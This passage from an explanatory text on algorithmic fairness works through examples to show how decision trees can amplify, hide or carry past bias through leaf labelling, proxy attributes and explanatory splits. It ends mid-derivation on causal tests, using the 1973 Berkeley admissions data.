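The admissions data from Žliobaitė and colleagues show how much depends on what the leaves do with the people who reach them. In the tree that splits only on programme, the shares of men and women in the computer science leaf differ by 60 points, and the leaf rates of 43% and 17% differ by 26. If the university admitted applicants at these rates, for instance by lottery within each programme, the gap would be 0.6 × 26 = 15.6 points, the same as the explained part with pooled rates. (Whether programme choice justifies those points is a separate question.)

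Most trees use labels instead of rates, and the gap then depends on the rule that sets the labels.

| Rule for using the leaves | Men accepted | Women accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit at the leaf rate | 37.8% | 22.2% | 15.6 points |
| Label each leaf by its majority outcome | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Accept every leaf with a rate above 30% | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

The 30% cut-off in the last row is reasonable because the university accepts 30% of applicants overall. With that cut-off, the tree admits everyone who applied to computer science and nobody who applied to medicine. The resulting gap between the groups is 60 points, almost three times the 22 points in the historical records. The split and the leaf rates are the same in all three rows, but the labels replace the 26-point difference between the leaves with a difference of either 0 or 100 points, which the formula then multiplies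 by 0.6.

A gap of zero is therefore no evidence of fairness when a model gives everyone the same answer. Liu and colleagues encountered this with a set of German credit records in which the bank had refused 30% of applicants. One of their models, a support vector machine, had no gap and an error rate of 30% because it approved everyone. They advise reading a model's gap together with its error rate and its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on favourable and on unfavourable cases.

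In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) give an extreme example of a cut-off enlarging a gap. A company has hired 49% of female and 51% of male applicants in the past. It trains a model that estimates these probabilities perfectly, then hires everyone whose estimated chance is at least one half. The company now hires every man and no women, so the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100. The cut-off alone causes this increase, even though a cut-off of one half makes the fewest mistakes in predicting the old decisions.

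To measure the effect, they define the *margin complement*, which is a person's final decision (1 or 0) minus their score. The gap in decisions equals the gap in scores plus the gap in average margin complements. At the university, the 30% cut-off adds 57 points to each computer science applicant's score and subtracts 17 from each medicine applicant's, a difference of 74 points. The groups differ by 60 points in their choice of programme, so the cut-off adds 0.6 × 74 = 44.4 points to the 15.6-point gap in scores. Majority labels subtract 43 points in computer science and 17 in medicine, a difference of 26, which removes 0.6 × 26 = 15.6 points and closes the gap.

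The hiring model uses sex directly, which a group-blind tree cannot do. Plecko and Bareinboim extend the example with an attribute such a tree could use, whether the applicant has a PhD. Suppose PhDs are 10 percentage points more common among men and raise the chance of being hired by 50 points. The difference in PhDs then contributes 5 points to the gap in scores. If the cut-off separates applicants with a PhD from those without one, the same difference contributes 10 points to the gap in decisions.

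An analyst also cannot correct for rounding by multiplying the gap in scores by a fixed number. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that no such number always gives the gap in decisions, and that the two gaps can differ by almost 100 points. A few people can also change a leaf's label. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) points out that small errors in an estimated probability can flip decisions near the cut-off. In a tree, the decision flips for everyone in the leaf at once. If the university had accepted 499 of its 1,000 computer science applicants, the majority label would be "reject" and the tree would have no gap. With 501 acceptances, the gap would be 60 points.

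### Data without a gap can produce a model with one

Liu and colleagues use an example with four people to show that a model's gap between groups can differ from the gap in its training data. One of the two women and one of the two men have the favourable outcome, so the data have no gap. The model's only input is performance, which is high for the successful woman and low for the other three people. A tree that splits on performance accepts her and rejects the other three, because two of those three had the unfavourable outcome. It therefore accepts half of the women and none of the men, a gap of 50 percentage points.

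Rounding explains only part of the gap. The leaf rates are 100% and 33%, so even without rounding them to labels, the average score would be 67% for women and 33% for men. This 33-point gap appears because a leaf gives men and women the same rate even where their outcomes differed. In the low-performance leaf, one of the two men succeeded and the only woman did not. In the data, that advantage for men offset the women's better performance. The tree averages the men's advantage away, so the performance difference is no longer offset. Rounding the rates to labels adds the remaining 17 points.

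At the university, averaging has the opposite effect. The differences inside the leaves and the difference between the leaves both favour men, so averaging reduces the gap from 22 points in the data to 15.6 points in the tree's scores.

Liu and colleagues also tested this with real records. They first ran a bias-correction method on the Adult data, which replaced the recorded incomes with predictions that hardly differed by sex. They used no explanatory attributes in this test, so the score is the total gap between the sexes. For the corrected labels, it was 0.007, or 0.7 points. They then trained five kinds of model on these labels and measured the gap in each model's own predictions.

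The decision tree had a score of 0.148, about 21 times that of its training data. The other models ranged from 0.092 for a neural network to 0.248 for a Bayesian network. The tree had the highest balanced accuracy of the five, 95%, but three of the other four had smaller gaps. The four-person example suggests a likely cause. Men in the Adult data work longer hours and differ from women in other ways that help to predict income. Labels with almost no overall gap therefore presumably favour women over men with similar attributes, an advantage that a group-blind tree cannot reproduce.

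Each wrong prediction changes the outcome of only one person, so a model's gap cannot differ from the gap in its training labels by more than the error rate for men plus the error rate for women. The researchers' conclusion that a model's discrimination is independent of the discrimination in its training data, unless the model makes no errors, is therefore too strong. The limit still allows large changes. The Adult tree made errors on 9% of people. Women are about a third of the data, so if all the errors had fallen on them, their error rate would have been around 27%, more than enough to allow a change of 14 points.

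Their other results fit this limit. On Canadian census data, the tree misclassified 4% of people, and the score rose from 0.034 to 0.045. On records of reoffending, it misclassified 9%, and the score rose from 0.097 to 0.109. On the German credit data, it misclassified 21%, and the score fell from 0.141 to zero. Models with few errors in both groups must have a gap close to the one in their training data, while other models may have a larger or smaller one.

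Later researchers call the increase *bias amplification*, which *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) defines as the gap in a model's predictions minus the gap in its data. By this measure, the Adult tree has a bias amplification of 14.1 points. The university's tree has 38 points with the 30% cut-off and −22 points with majority labels.

Unequal group sizes can also amplify a gap. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show in *When majority rules, minority loses* that standard training can produce models that fit the majority and neglect features specific to the minority. Their theory covers models trained by gradient descent, such as neural networks, but not greedy trees. However, a leaf rate also gives the larger group more weight, as the pooled rate for medicine does. In computer science, where men are the majority, the leaf rate is 2 points below the men's rate and 8 points above the women's.

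## When a split on an explanatory attribute carries past bias

A tree that sorts the university's applicants only by programme admits women at a lower rate than men. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, this difference cannot be discrimination, because programme is an explanatory attribute, but Žliobaitė and colleagues argue that it can be, because the tree learned its admission rates from the decisions of interviewers who marked women down.

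### Why the conditional score is always zero

By Lemma 4 in Liu and colleagues, if every test in a tree uses an explanatory attribute, the tree's predictions are free of discrimination, meaning that their conditional score is zero. Lemma 5 extends this to any model whose only inputs are explanatory attributes.

The proof takes two lines. Such a model's prediction is a function $M(e)$ of the explanatory values alone, so men and women in the same stratum have the same favourable rate. Every gap inside a stratum is therefore zero, and so is their weighted average:

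$$S=\sum_e P(e)\,\bigl(M(e)-M(e)\bigr)=0.$$

The proof doesn't use the training labels, so the score is zero even if those labels were grossly unfair. Suppose the interviewers had rejected every woman and accepted men at the usual rates. The programme-only tree would have leaf rates of 5% for medicine (50 of 1,000) and 36% for computer science (360 of 1,000). Admitting applicants at those rates would let in 29.8% of men and 11.2% of women, and the conditional score would still be zero.

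Liu and colleagues reach Lemma 4 slightly differently. They argue that everyone in a leaf gets the same label, so no leaf contains a gap and the average gap across leaves is zero. But that is true of any tree, including one that splits on sex. The lemma holds because explanatory splits never divide a stratum between leaves, whereas a split on another attribute can. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not hold for trees in general, but justify it here by saying that the explanatory attributes explain the differences between leaves, which is true only if one has already accepted those differences.

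The lemmas are more informative in reverse, for inferring from a tree's predictions which attributes it used. Liu and colleagues trained a tree on the Adult data whose predictions had a conditional score of 15 points, against 17 in the records. By Lemma 5, the tree must have used something besides the four attributes they accepted as explanatory, possibly marriage. It also concentrated the gap among fewer people. In the records, every stratum had a gap above 5 points. In the predictions, only 31% of people were in such strata, but the average gap there was 49 points.

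### The rate for each stratum also has to be right

Žliobaitė and colleagues set two conditions for a classifier. With $P_c$ for the classifier's acceptance rates and $r(e)$ for the reference rate, they are

$$P_c(+\mid e,m)=P_c(+\mid e,f)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P_c(+\mid e)=r(e).$$

The left equation requires equal treatment within each stratum, which Lemma 5 guarantees. The right equation requires the stratum's rate to be correct. Without this second requirement, a classifier can treat men and women in each programme alike and still underestimate everyone's chances in programmes that mostly women choose.

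This happens in the admissions example. The programme-only tree has a gap of 15.6 points when the university admits at the leaf rates, but programme choice explains only 12 of those points.

| | Tree's rate | Reference rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 17% | 20% | −3 points |
| Computer science | 43% | 40% | +3 points |
| All women | 22.2% | 24% | −1.8 points |
| All men | 37.8% | 36% | +1.8 points |
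| Gap between men and women | 15.6 points | 12 points | 3.6 points |

The remaining 3.6 points come from the interviewers' bias against women, which the tree has turned into a low admission rate for medicine. The tree admits 18 fewer women and 18 more men than the reference rates would. It treats men and women who applied to the same subject alike, so the 200 men who applied to medicine also lose 3 points, and the 200 women who applied to computer science gain 3.

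A short derivation shows how much bias gets through in general. Let $\pi(e)$ be men's share of stratum $e$ and $g(e)$ the historical gap there. The leaf rate weights men by $\pi(e)$, while the reference rate weights them by one half, so the two differ by $(\pi(e)-\tfrac12)\,g(e)$. The bias that passes into the tree's gap is then

$$\sum_e \bigl(P(e\mid m)-P(e\mid f)\bigr)\bigl(\pi(e)-\tfrac12\bigr)\,g(e).$$

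If the historical gap is the same size $g$ in every stratum, this simplifies to $R^2 g$, where $R^2$ measures how well the strata separate the sexes. For the university, that is 0.36 × 10 = 3.6 points, so withholding sex removed 6.4 of the 10 unexplained points. It would have removed all 10 if men and women had chosen programmes in the same proportions, and none if every woman had applied to medicine and every man to computer science.

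The conditional score can't detect this. If another university's interviewers were fair and accepted 17% of applicants to medicine and 43% to computer science, whatever their sex, its records would produce the same programme-only tree, with the same 15.6-point gap and the same score of zero. There, though, programme choice would explain the whole gap. Only the historical acceptance rates of men and women within each programme distinguish the two universities. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that bias in historical data can pass into a model "with a false claim of fairness".

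Lemma 4 assesses the tree correctly if the historical rates are trustworthy. Otherwise, a score of zero shows only that the tree is consistent. A defender of the tree could argue that the correct rate is a matter of opinion and calculate the reference rates by pooling all applicants. The tree would then meet both conditions automatically, and the 3.6 points would count as explained. But pooled rates include the interviewers' bias, and the other reference rates all give 12 explained points here.

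### A simulation with a known amount of bias

Žliobaitė and colleagues tested this on simulated applicants, where they controlled the bias. They generated 10,000 women and 10,000 men and gave each a whole-number test score from 1 to 100, with every score equally likely. The university accepts anyone whose adjusted score is above 70. The adjustment subtracts 10 points for medicine and adds 10 for computer science, and it also subtracts 5 for women and adds 5 for men.

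With both adjustments, women need a score above 85 for medicine and men need one above 75. For computer science, the cut-offs are 65 for women and 55 for men. These rules produce the original example's acceptance rates of 15%, 25%, 35% and 45%.

The researchers varied the share of women applying to medicine from none to all, with men making the opposite choices, so each programme kept the same number of applicants. They then trained a decision tree on programme and test score, without sex. There were three cases:

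- **Only explainable:** the programme adjustment applies, but the sex adjustment does not.
- **Only bad:** the sex adjustment applies, but the programme adjustment does not.
- **Both:** both adjustments apply.

The table shows the percentage-point gaps that these rules imply when 80% of women and 20% of men apply to medicine, assuming the tree finds the most accurate cut-offs.

| Case | Total gap in records | Unexplained in records | Total gap in tree | Unexplained in tree |
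|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only explainable | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Only bad | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 22 | 10 | 18 | 6 |

When the programmes really differ in difficulty and nobody discriminates, the tree reproduces a gap that is entirely explained. Liu and colleagues' reading of their lemmas is correct in this case.

In the "only bad" case, a tree learns to discriminate through programme, an attribute that had no effect on the original decisions. The interviewers accept everyone who scores above 75 and reject everyone at 65 or below. In between, they accept all the men and reject all the women. The tree can't split on sex, but 80% of the computer science applicants in this band are men and 80% of the medicine applicants are women. Splitting the band by programme therefore has an information gain of 0.28 bits, and the tree sets a cut-off of 75 for medicine and 65 for computer science. A university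 could avoid the problem in this case by dropping programme as well as sex, since programme carries no useful information about who qualifies.

In the combined case, dropping programme would reduce accuracy, because programme also reflects a real difference in difficulty. The tree carries over 6 points of bias, compared with 3.6 for the programme-only tree, because it gives everyone in a score band the same label instead of admitting a percentage of them. Under this labelling, the bias grows in proportion to the difference between men's and women's programme choices.

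The total gap can again favor women despite bias against them if most men apply to medicine. With both adjustments, if 10% of women and 90% of men apply to medicine, the university accepts 33% of women and 27% of men. Fair interviewers would have accepted 38% of women and 22% of men. The tree accepts 34% of women and 26% of men, a gap 8 points smaller than the fair one, so 8 points of bias against women remain. Equalizing the overall rates would make these women even worse off.

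These results all depend on taking the reference rates from the historical records. Within each programme, the tree accepts men and women at the same rate, so if the reference rates came from its own decisions, every gap would count as explained. In the "only bad" case, for instance, the tree accepts 25% of applicants to medicine and 35% to computer science. With those rates as the reference, all 6 points of the gap would count as explained, even though the gap exists only because of bias.

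In *PreCoF*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) apply the formula to a model's own predictions and show another way it can mislead. Their model predicts exam results for ten pupils. It predicts that anyone who goes to a certain school or has a low IQ will fail, so two of the five boys and one of the five girls are predicted to pass. No boy shares a hobby with a girl. When the reference rates are taken from the predictions, hobby explains the entire 20-point gap, although the model never uses it.

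In reality, three of the five girls and two of the five boys passed. With those results as the reference, the same formula leaves 40 points unexplained. If someone accepted school and IQ as explanatory, the model would get a conditional score of zero under Lemma 5, even though it turned the girls' 20-point lead into a 20-point deficit.

### Trees trained without sex on real records

Žliobaitė and colleagues also trained trees on the Adult and Dutch Census data, using every attribute except sex. They built the trees with J48, an implementation of C4.5, and tested them on records not used in training. They then measured the unexplained part of each tree's gap, treating one attribute at a time as explanatory.

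In the Adult data, much of the unexplained gap remained after sex was removed. The effect was weaker in the Dutch data, as the $R^2$ formula predicts, because a tree can reproduce bias against women only to the extent that its other attributes identify them. The simulation is better evidence for this mechanism, since tests with a single explanatory attribute can overstate the bias in real records. Still, the census results make it plausible that the mechanism matters in practice.

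Later experiments suggest why removing sex has so little effect on the Adult data. Goethals and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. Its total gap was 17.0 points with sex among the inputs and 17.1 without it. Removing marital status as well lowered the gap only to 16.8. Relationship status was still available to the forest, and only men in the data have the value "husband".

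In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a tree without access to marital status relied on relationship status, which was essentially a more detailed version of it. Conversely, in *Talking Trees*, a tree built without relationship status had marital status at its root. The language model building that tree proposed removing both attributes and adjusting the tree's depth so that similar splits would not reappear.

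Removing attributes works better when one attribute carries most of the information about the group. Goethals and colleagues tested this with a model that predicted reoffending from records of young offenders in Catalonia. The gap between locals and foreigners was 17.5 points. It fell to 11.9 when they withheld foreign status, and to 1.0 when they also withheld national group. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point in total.

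Withholding the protected attribute can also widen the gap. In a set of Portuguese school records, girls had better average marks than boys in each of two schools, but more of them attended the school with lower marks. A random forest with access to sex predicted above-average marks for 61.0% of boys and 56.6% of girls. Without sex, it predicted them for 64.6% of boys and 53.1% of girls, so the gap grew from about 4 points to 11.5. The model could no longer use sex to account for girls' better marks within each school, but it could still predict lower marks for them based on the school they attended. The example illustrates the effect clearly but is weak statistical evidence, because the published percentages fit a test set of 82 boys and 113 girls, in which the change amounts to three more boys and four fewer girls predicted to have above-average marks.

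### Stand-ins that hide sex inside a tree

A tree can depend heavily on sex without containing a test on it, even when sex is among the available attributes. Suppose the tree splits first on whether a person is a husband. Everyone on the "husband" branch is a man, so a further split on sex would put all the cases into one part and none into the other. Entropy would be the same before and after, and the information gain would be zero:

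$$\text{Gain}=H(p)-1\cdot H(p)=0.$$

The learner will therefore never split on sex below that branch. The other branch contains both sexes, so splitting on sex there can still give some information gain.

Splitting on an attribute that closely matches sex removes most of the information gain from a later split on sex, even if the match is imperfect. In the "only bad" simulation, sex alone decides the outcome for applicants with scores from 66 to 75, so splitting them by sex gains one bit. If the tree has already split them on an attribute that matches sex for 95% of men and 95% of women, then splitting on sex gains only 0.29 bits. If the match is 99%, the gain falls to 0.08 bits, and a learner that stops at small gains would leave sex out. Someone who reads the finished tree would find no test on sex and might conclude that sex did not matter.

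If relationship status matched sex perfectly and carried no other information, the two would have the same information gain at the root. Relationship status can have a higher gain because it also records whether a person is married. In the Adult data, 45% of married people and 7% of unmarried or divorced people have high incomes, according to Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. The difference between men and women is much smaller, at 31% against 11%.

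Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, found such a split in a decision tree they trained on the Adult data without the sex attribute, as a bank might do to decide on loans. They measured how strongly the result of each part of the tree was associated with sex and how much that part influenced the final decision. The test at the root, which compared a numerical code for relationship status with 0.5, scored high on both. If the codes follow alphabetical order, as they often do, this test separates husbands from everyone else, including wives.

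Datta and colleagues expected a human reviewer to reject this use of relationship status, but they did not consider every such association unacceptable. In a tree trained on Japanese credit records, the first split was on whether the applicant was unemployed. Unemployment was also associated with sex, but it could be a legitimate concern for a lender. Their method therefore leaves the final judgement to people.

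They also describe how a tree could conceal discrimination from anyone who looks only at its decisions. A bank uses postcodes to favour applicants from mostly white areas. To mask this, it also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and would probably decline. Offers then show no association with race, although the tree uses postcode to identify race. If someone had accepted postcode and interest as explanatory, the tree's total gap and conditional score would both be zero.

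Reading the tests in a tree does not settle whether it uses a protected attribute. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves that whenever known facts about a population make one attribute a proxy for another, one can construct two equivalent decision processes, only one of which counts as biased under a definition based on their explanations. A reviewer who doesn't know those facts will not recognize the proxy. In the Adult data, for example, the reviewer has to know that "husband" means "man".

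*InfoGram and Admissible Machine Learning* (2021) describes a partial method for finding stand-ins automatically. It measures how much information the protected attributes add about the outcome once the other attributes are known. A small value can mean that people with similar attributes received similar outcomes regardless of sex or race. But as the information-gain example shows, the value is also small when the other attributes already include a close stand-in for sex. The method therefore also searches for inadmissible attributes, and in the Adult data it flags relationship status.

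An attribute that reveals little about group membership on average can still identify some of the group's members. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works at the lender Upstart, gives the example of a yes-or-no attribute that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for some people within it. If 20 of 1,000 women have the value "yes" and none of 1,000 men do, knowing the attribute provides only 0.01 bits of information about sex on average. Yet a tree can isolate those 20 women with one split and refuse them all.

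Sharma proposes testing each attribute by its most revealing value instead of its average. The test measures how many times more common that value is inside the group than outside it, a ratio called the *Bayes factor*. At the university, 80% of women and 20% of men choose medicine, so that choice has a Bayes factor of 4 for women. A cutoff on this ratio is equally strict for groups of any size, unlike a fixed percentage. For example, a rule that flags a value when at least 95% of the people who have it belong to the group requires a Bayes factor of 19 if the group makes up half the population, but about 614 if it makes up 3%.

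The test doesn't determine which attributes are acceptable. Lenders commonly treat credit scores as legitimate even though they differ between demographic groups. Sharma suggests using the Bayes factors of such accepted attributes to guide the choice of threshold. A high Bayes factor shows that an attribute could carry bias, but whether it does depends on the past decisions and on how the model uses the attribute.

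### How biased labels pass through associated attributes

Removing a protected attribute changes the influence of other attributes associated with it. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) call this effect *induced discrimination* in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*. Their main example is a bank whose clerks set interest rates by salary and race but ignore postcode. A linear regression that includes race recovers this rule and gives postcode no weight. If the bank removes race before training, the regression gives postcode a weight proportional to its correlation with race. Applicants from some areas then pay more because of their postcode.

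The effect arises because a model trained without race cannot separate its influence from that of postcode. Grabowicz and colleagues therefore keep the protected attribute during training and average it out afterwards. At the university, a model trained on sex and programme would learn all four historical acceptance rates. Averaging the men's and women's rates within each programme, with equal weights because the groups are the same size, gives 20% and 40%, the reference rates that the group-blind tree missed.

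Ceccon and colleagues used real data to test how much biased labels matter. In the training data, they changed a share of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, then trained models without the protected attribute. They left the test data unaltered to see the effect of the added bias. Among people whose recorded outcome was favourable, they measured the gap in acceptance rates between groups.

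They also measured how well the other attributes predicted the group, using the *AUC*, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table gives their results for logistic regression, with gaps in percentage points.

| Data and protected attribute | AUC for the group | No labels changed | 20% changed | All changed |
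|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Community crime rates, ethnicity | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| COMPAS reoffending records, ethnicity | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Folktables employment records, ethnicity | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The added bias had the largest effect where other attributes identified the group well. When the researchers removed the most revealing attributes from the Adult data one at a time, the effect weakened. Random forests also developed larger gaps as the labels became more biased, so the problem is not limited to logistic regression.

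Added bias can do harm even when it widens the gap only slightly. In the employment records, the model also accepted fewer qualified people from the advantaged group as the bias increased. It could not identify the disadvantaged group well enough to apply the bias only to its members, so it applied some of it to everyone. The same thing happens to the 200 men who apply to medicine at the university.

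Collecting more data on a disadvantaged group does not solve the problem if the labels are biased. With 20% of the labels changed, models trained without any of the group's records had a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, although most of the differences were within the variation between runs. Similarly, in the university example, a programme-only tree trained on men alone would learn rates of 25% and 45%, which produce a gap of 12 points, all of it explained. But with the original Adult labels, leaving women out of the training data raised the gap from 8 points to 21.

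Žliobaitė and colleagues correct the rate for each stratum on the assumption that all the bias in the records came from decision-makers treating men and women in the same stratum differently. Suppose the university had cut the acceptance rate for medicine from 40% to 20% because the programme attracted women. Men and women would have equal rates within each programme, so the average of their rates would be 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. The formula would count the whole 12-point gap as explained, and a tree that reproduced those rates would meet both conditions. Comparing men and women within programmes cannot reveal bias against a programme, so detecting it requires evidence about why the university made medicine harder to enter.

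## Causal tests of whether an explanatory path is fair

A decision tree does not identify what causes a programme to be hard to enter. Each path shows only that people with certain attributes had a certain outcome more often. The claim that an attribute explains a gap is stronger. It means that the groups have different outcomes *because* they differ in that attribute.

*Causal Decision Trees* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2015) uses invented patients to illustrate the difference between prediction and causation. A tree that predicts recovery from a disease splits on whether a patient uses the dating app Tinder, since users recover more often. Most users are young, and young people recover anyway, so the split predicts recovery well even though the app doesn't cause it.

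Li and colleagues also construct 80 records that a tree with two tests classifies without error. Testing whether the root attribute affects the outcome requires comparing records that match on the other two attributes. Those two attributes divide the records into four groups, only one of which contains both values of the root attribute. All 30 records in that group have the same outcome, so the data provide no evidence that the root attribute affects the outcome.

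An alternative, the *causal decision tree*, splits only on an attribute that is still associated with the outcome among records that match on all the other attributes. This would rule out Tinder if the data include age. But holding the other attributes constant can also mislead, depending on how they came to be associated with the group and the outcome.

### Four roles an attribute can play

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A *directed path* follows the arrows forward, for instance from sex to programme choice to admission. An attribute's position in the graph determines how splitting on it affects the measured gap.

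A *mediator* is a variable on a directed path from the group to the outcome, such as programme choice at the invented university. Comparing men and women within each programme removes the part of the gap that runs through programme choice, leaving 10 of the 22 points.

A *common cause* influences both the protected attribute and the outcome, and leaving it out can hide discrimination. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) gives an example in which the protected attribute is a past conviction, since some US states forbid employers to discriminate on that ground. Sex is the common cause in the invented data, where men are far more likely to have a conviction and employers prefer men. Employers hire 5.95% of people with a conviction and 5.15% of people without one, so a conviction seems to do no harm. Splitting on sex reveals a large harm. Employers hire 6% of men with a conviction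 and 20% of men without one, and 1% of women with a conviction and 5% of women without one. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, a conviction lowers the chance of being hired from 12.5% to 3.5%.

A *proxy* is a variable that reveals the group, and the effect of splitting on it depends on whether the decision-maker used it. If an employer marks women down and ignores hair length, the gap between men and women is just as large among long-haired applicants as among all applicants. If the employer rejects people for their names, a split on names removes the gap and hides the discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser mention experiments in which researchers sent out identical résumés under white-sounding and African-American-sounding names. In a causal graph, a name that influences the employer looks exactly like a mediator, and only a judgement that names should not affect hiring makes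 its use unacceptable.

A *collider* is an attribute that two others both influence, and splitting on it can create a gap where none exists. A hypothetical firm has 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group is skilled. It pays a bonus to every skilled employee and to nobody else. It has promoted all the skilled employees and half of the unskilled men to a senior grade, but none of the unskilled women.

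| Grade | Men | Men with a bonus | Women | Women with a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 75 | 50 (67%) | 50 | 50 (100%) |
| Junior | 25 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |

The bonuses are fair, and the total gap is zero. But an auditor who accepts grade as explanatory will find a 33-point gap among senior staff and a conditional score of about 21 points, both in favour of women. These figures arise because the promotions favoured men, so a senior woman must be skilled but a senior man may not be.

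The records alone often cannot show which role an attribute plays. Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues (2015), in *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination*, consider a bank that refuses loans to people with low incomes, in a data set where women earn less. If the association between being female and low income is just a coincidence in that sample, they call the link between sex and refusal spurious. If being female causes the low income, they want to detect discrimination. A tree that splits on income is the same in both cases. Their method requires the analyst to order the attributes by time, which at least rules out income as a cause of sex.

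Software that infers a graph from data does not remove the uncertainty. *Causal Humility* (2026) applied three such procedures to the same attributes in the Adult data. Paths that matter for fairness could appear in one resulting graph and be missing or unresolved in another.

### The Berkeley admissions of 1973

A well-known dispute over an explanatory attribute concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In autumn 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to its 101 departments. The university admitted about 44.2% of the men and 34.6% of the women.

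Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) investigated whether this 9.6-point gap came from discrimination by comparing men and women within each department. They found that admission rates did not differ significantly by sex. A larger proportion of women than men had applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. According to Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bickel and his colleagues concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination and attributed the gap to biases in society.

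When an association in a whole population disappears or reverses in each of its parts, statisticians call it *Simpson's paradox*. The arithmetic is the same as for the explained part of a gap. Whether the figures clear the admissions committees of sex discrimination is a causal question. The usual argument that they do relies on a graph with three arrows: sex influences department choice, department choice influences admission, and sex may also influence admission directly. If nothing else connects these three variables, comparing applicants within departments isolates the direct effect of sex on admission.

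Even on that assumption, equal admission rates within departments would not show that sex has no effect on admission, although a significant gap would show that it does. Bhadane and colleagues construct a case that amounts to a committee tossing a coin for each applicant and, in a given department, admitting women on heads and men on tails. Both sexes have a 50% chance of admission, but every applicant's result depends on their sex.

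### Kruskal's objection

The statistician William Kruskal raised a more serious problem in an exchange with Bickel published in 1977. Some unrecorded attribute, such as an applicant's state of residence, might influence both the choice of department and the admission decision. Bhadane and colleagues suggest technical skill as another such attribute. Department would then be a collider as well as a mediator, and the men and women compared within each department would differ in the unrecorded attribute.

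A constructed example shows how completely this can hide discrimination. In it, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to two departments, and half of each sex is well prepared. Both departments admit 60% of well-prepared men and 20% of other men. They admit women at rates 8 points lower, 52% and 12%. Within each sex, well-prepared applicants are more likely to choose department B, and men choose it more often than women.

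| Department | Sex | Well prepared | Others | Admitted | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Women | 300 | 450 | 210 | 28% |
| A | Men | 50 | 200 | 70 | 28% |
| B | Women | 200 | 50 | 110 | 44% |
| B | Men | 450 | 300 | 330 | 44% |

In total, 40% of men and 32% of women get in. Discrimination causes the whole 8-point gap, because men and women are equally well prepared overall and the departments have the same standards. But men and women get in at the same rate within each department, so the formula for the explained part attributes all 8 points to department choice. The rates match because the women in each department are better prepared than the men there, by 20 percentage points, which exactly offsets the penalty. An auditor without data on preparation would see the pattern that Bickel and colleagues saw at Berkeley.

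Bhadane and colleagues asked what the records can still prove if such an attribute may exist. They used a result that Pearl published in 1995 about *instrumental variables*, which influence an outcome only through some other variable. If the committees ignore sex, then sex is an instrumental variable: it affects admission only through department choice. For every department $d$, the data must then satisfy

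$$\max_s P(d,+\mid s)+\max_s P(d,-\mid s)\le 1,$$

where $P(d,+\mid s)$ is the share of all applicants of sex $s$ who apply to $d$ and get in, and $P(d,-\mid s)$ is the share who apply there and are rejected.

To see why, suppose every applicant applied to department $d$. It would admit some share of them and reject the rest. If it ignores sex, and nothing influences both sex and the applicants' other qualities, these shares are the same for men and women. The applicants who actually applied to $d$ and got in are among those it would have admitted, so the share of men or of women who did so cannot exceed the share it would admit. Likewise, the share of either sex who applied to $d$ and were rejected cannot exceed the share it would reject. Those two hypothetical shares add up to 1, so the share of one sex actually admitted to $d$ plus the share of the other actually rejected by it cannot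 exceed 1.

Under these assumptions, data that violate the inequality would therefore prove discrimination. Bhadane and colleagues also prove that if the data satisfy it for every department, some model without a direct effect of sex fits them perfectly, so no other test of the same three attributes could prove discrimination in cases where this one cannot.

They ran the test on the counts for Berkeley's six largest departments, which come with the statistics program R. They drew a million samples from the range of admission patterns compatible with these counts, and every one satisfied the inequalities. They concluded that Berkeley's fairness is "undecidable" from the available data.

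The test could not have found a violation in these data. For each department, the sum in the inequality is at most the share of all male applicants who applied there plus the share of all female applicants who did. It can exceed 1 only if more than half of the applicants of at least one sex applied to that department. None of the six departments attracted even a third of either sex, so the inequalities would have held even if every committee had rejected every woman.

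The invented university also passes, with a sum of 0.80 in both programmes, although its interviewers favour men by 10 percentage points. If there may be an unseen cause, the bounds that Bhadane and colleagues give for the direct effect are wide. In medicine, being a woman could lower an applicant's chance of admission by up to 73 percentage points or raise it by up to 27.

Their second case covers 5,239 doctoral students at a large Dutch university between 2011 and 2021. Among them, 6.57% of men and 3.68% of women graduated *cum laude*, and the gap remains within academic fields. If no unobserved variable influences both field and distinction, the awards were unfair. If one does, the inequalities again hold and the answer is again "undecidable". Data on the suspected common cause would help settle the question more than a better test would.

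### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

A yes-or-no test does not measure the size of an effect. For that, Pearl proposed imagining that all the women at Berkeley keep their choice of department but write "male" on the application form. The resulting change in their admission rate is the *natural direct effect*. With $y_{s,e}$ for the outcome of a person whose sex is set to $s$ and whose mediator is set to $e$, and $E_f$ for the value the mediator would take if the person were a woman, it is

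$$\text{NDE}=P(y_{m,E_f}=+)-P(y_f=+).$$

If no unseen cause connects the three attributes, this equals

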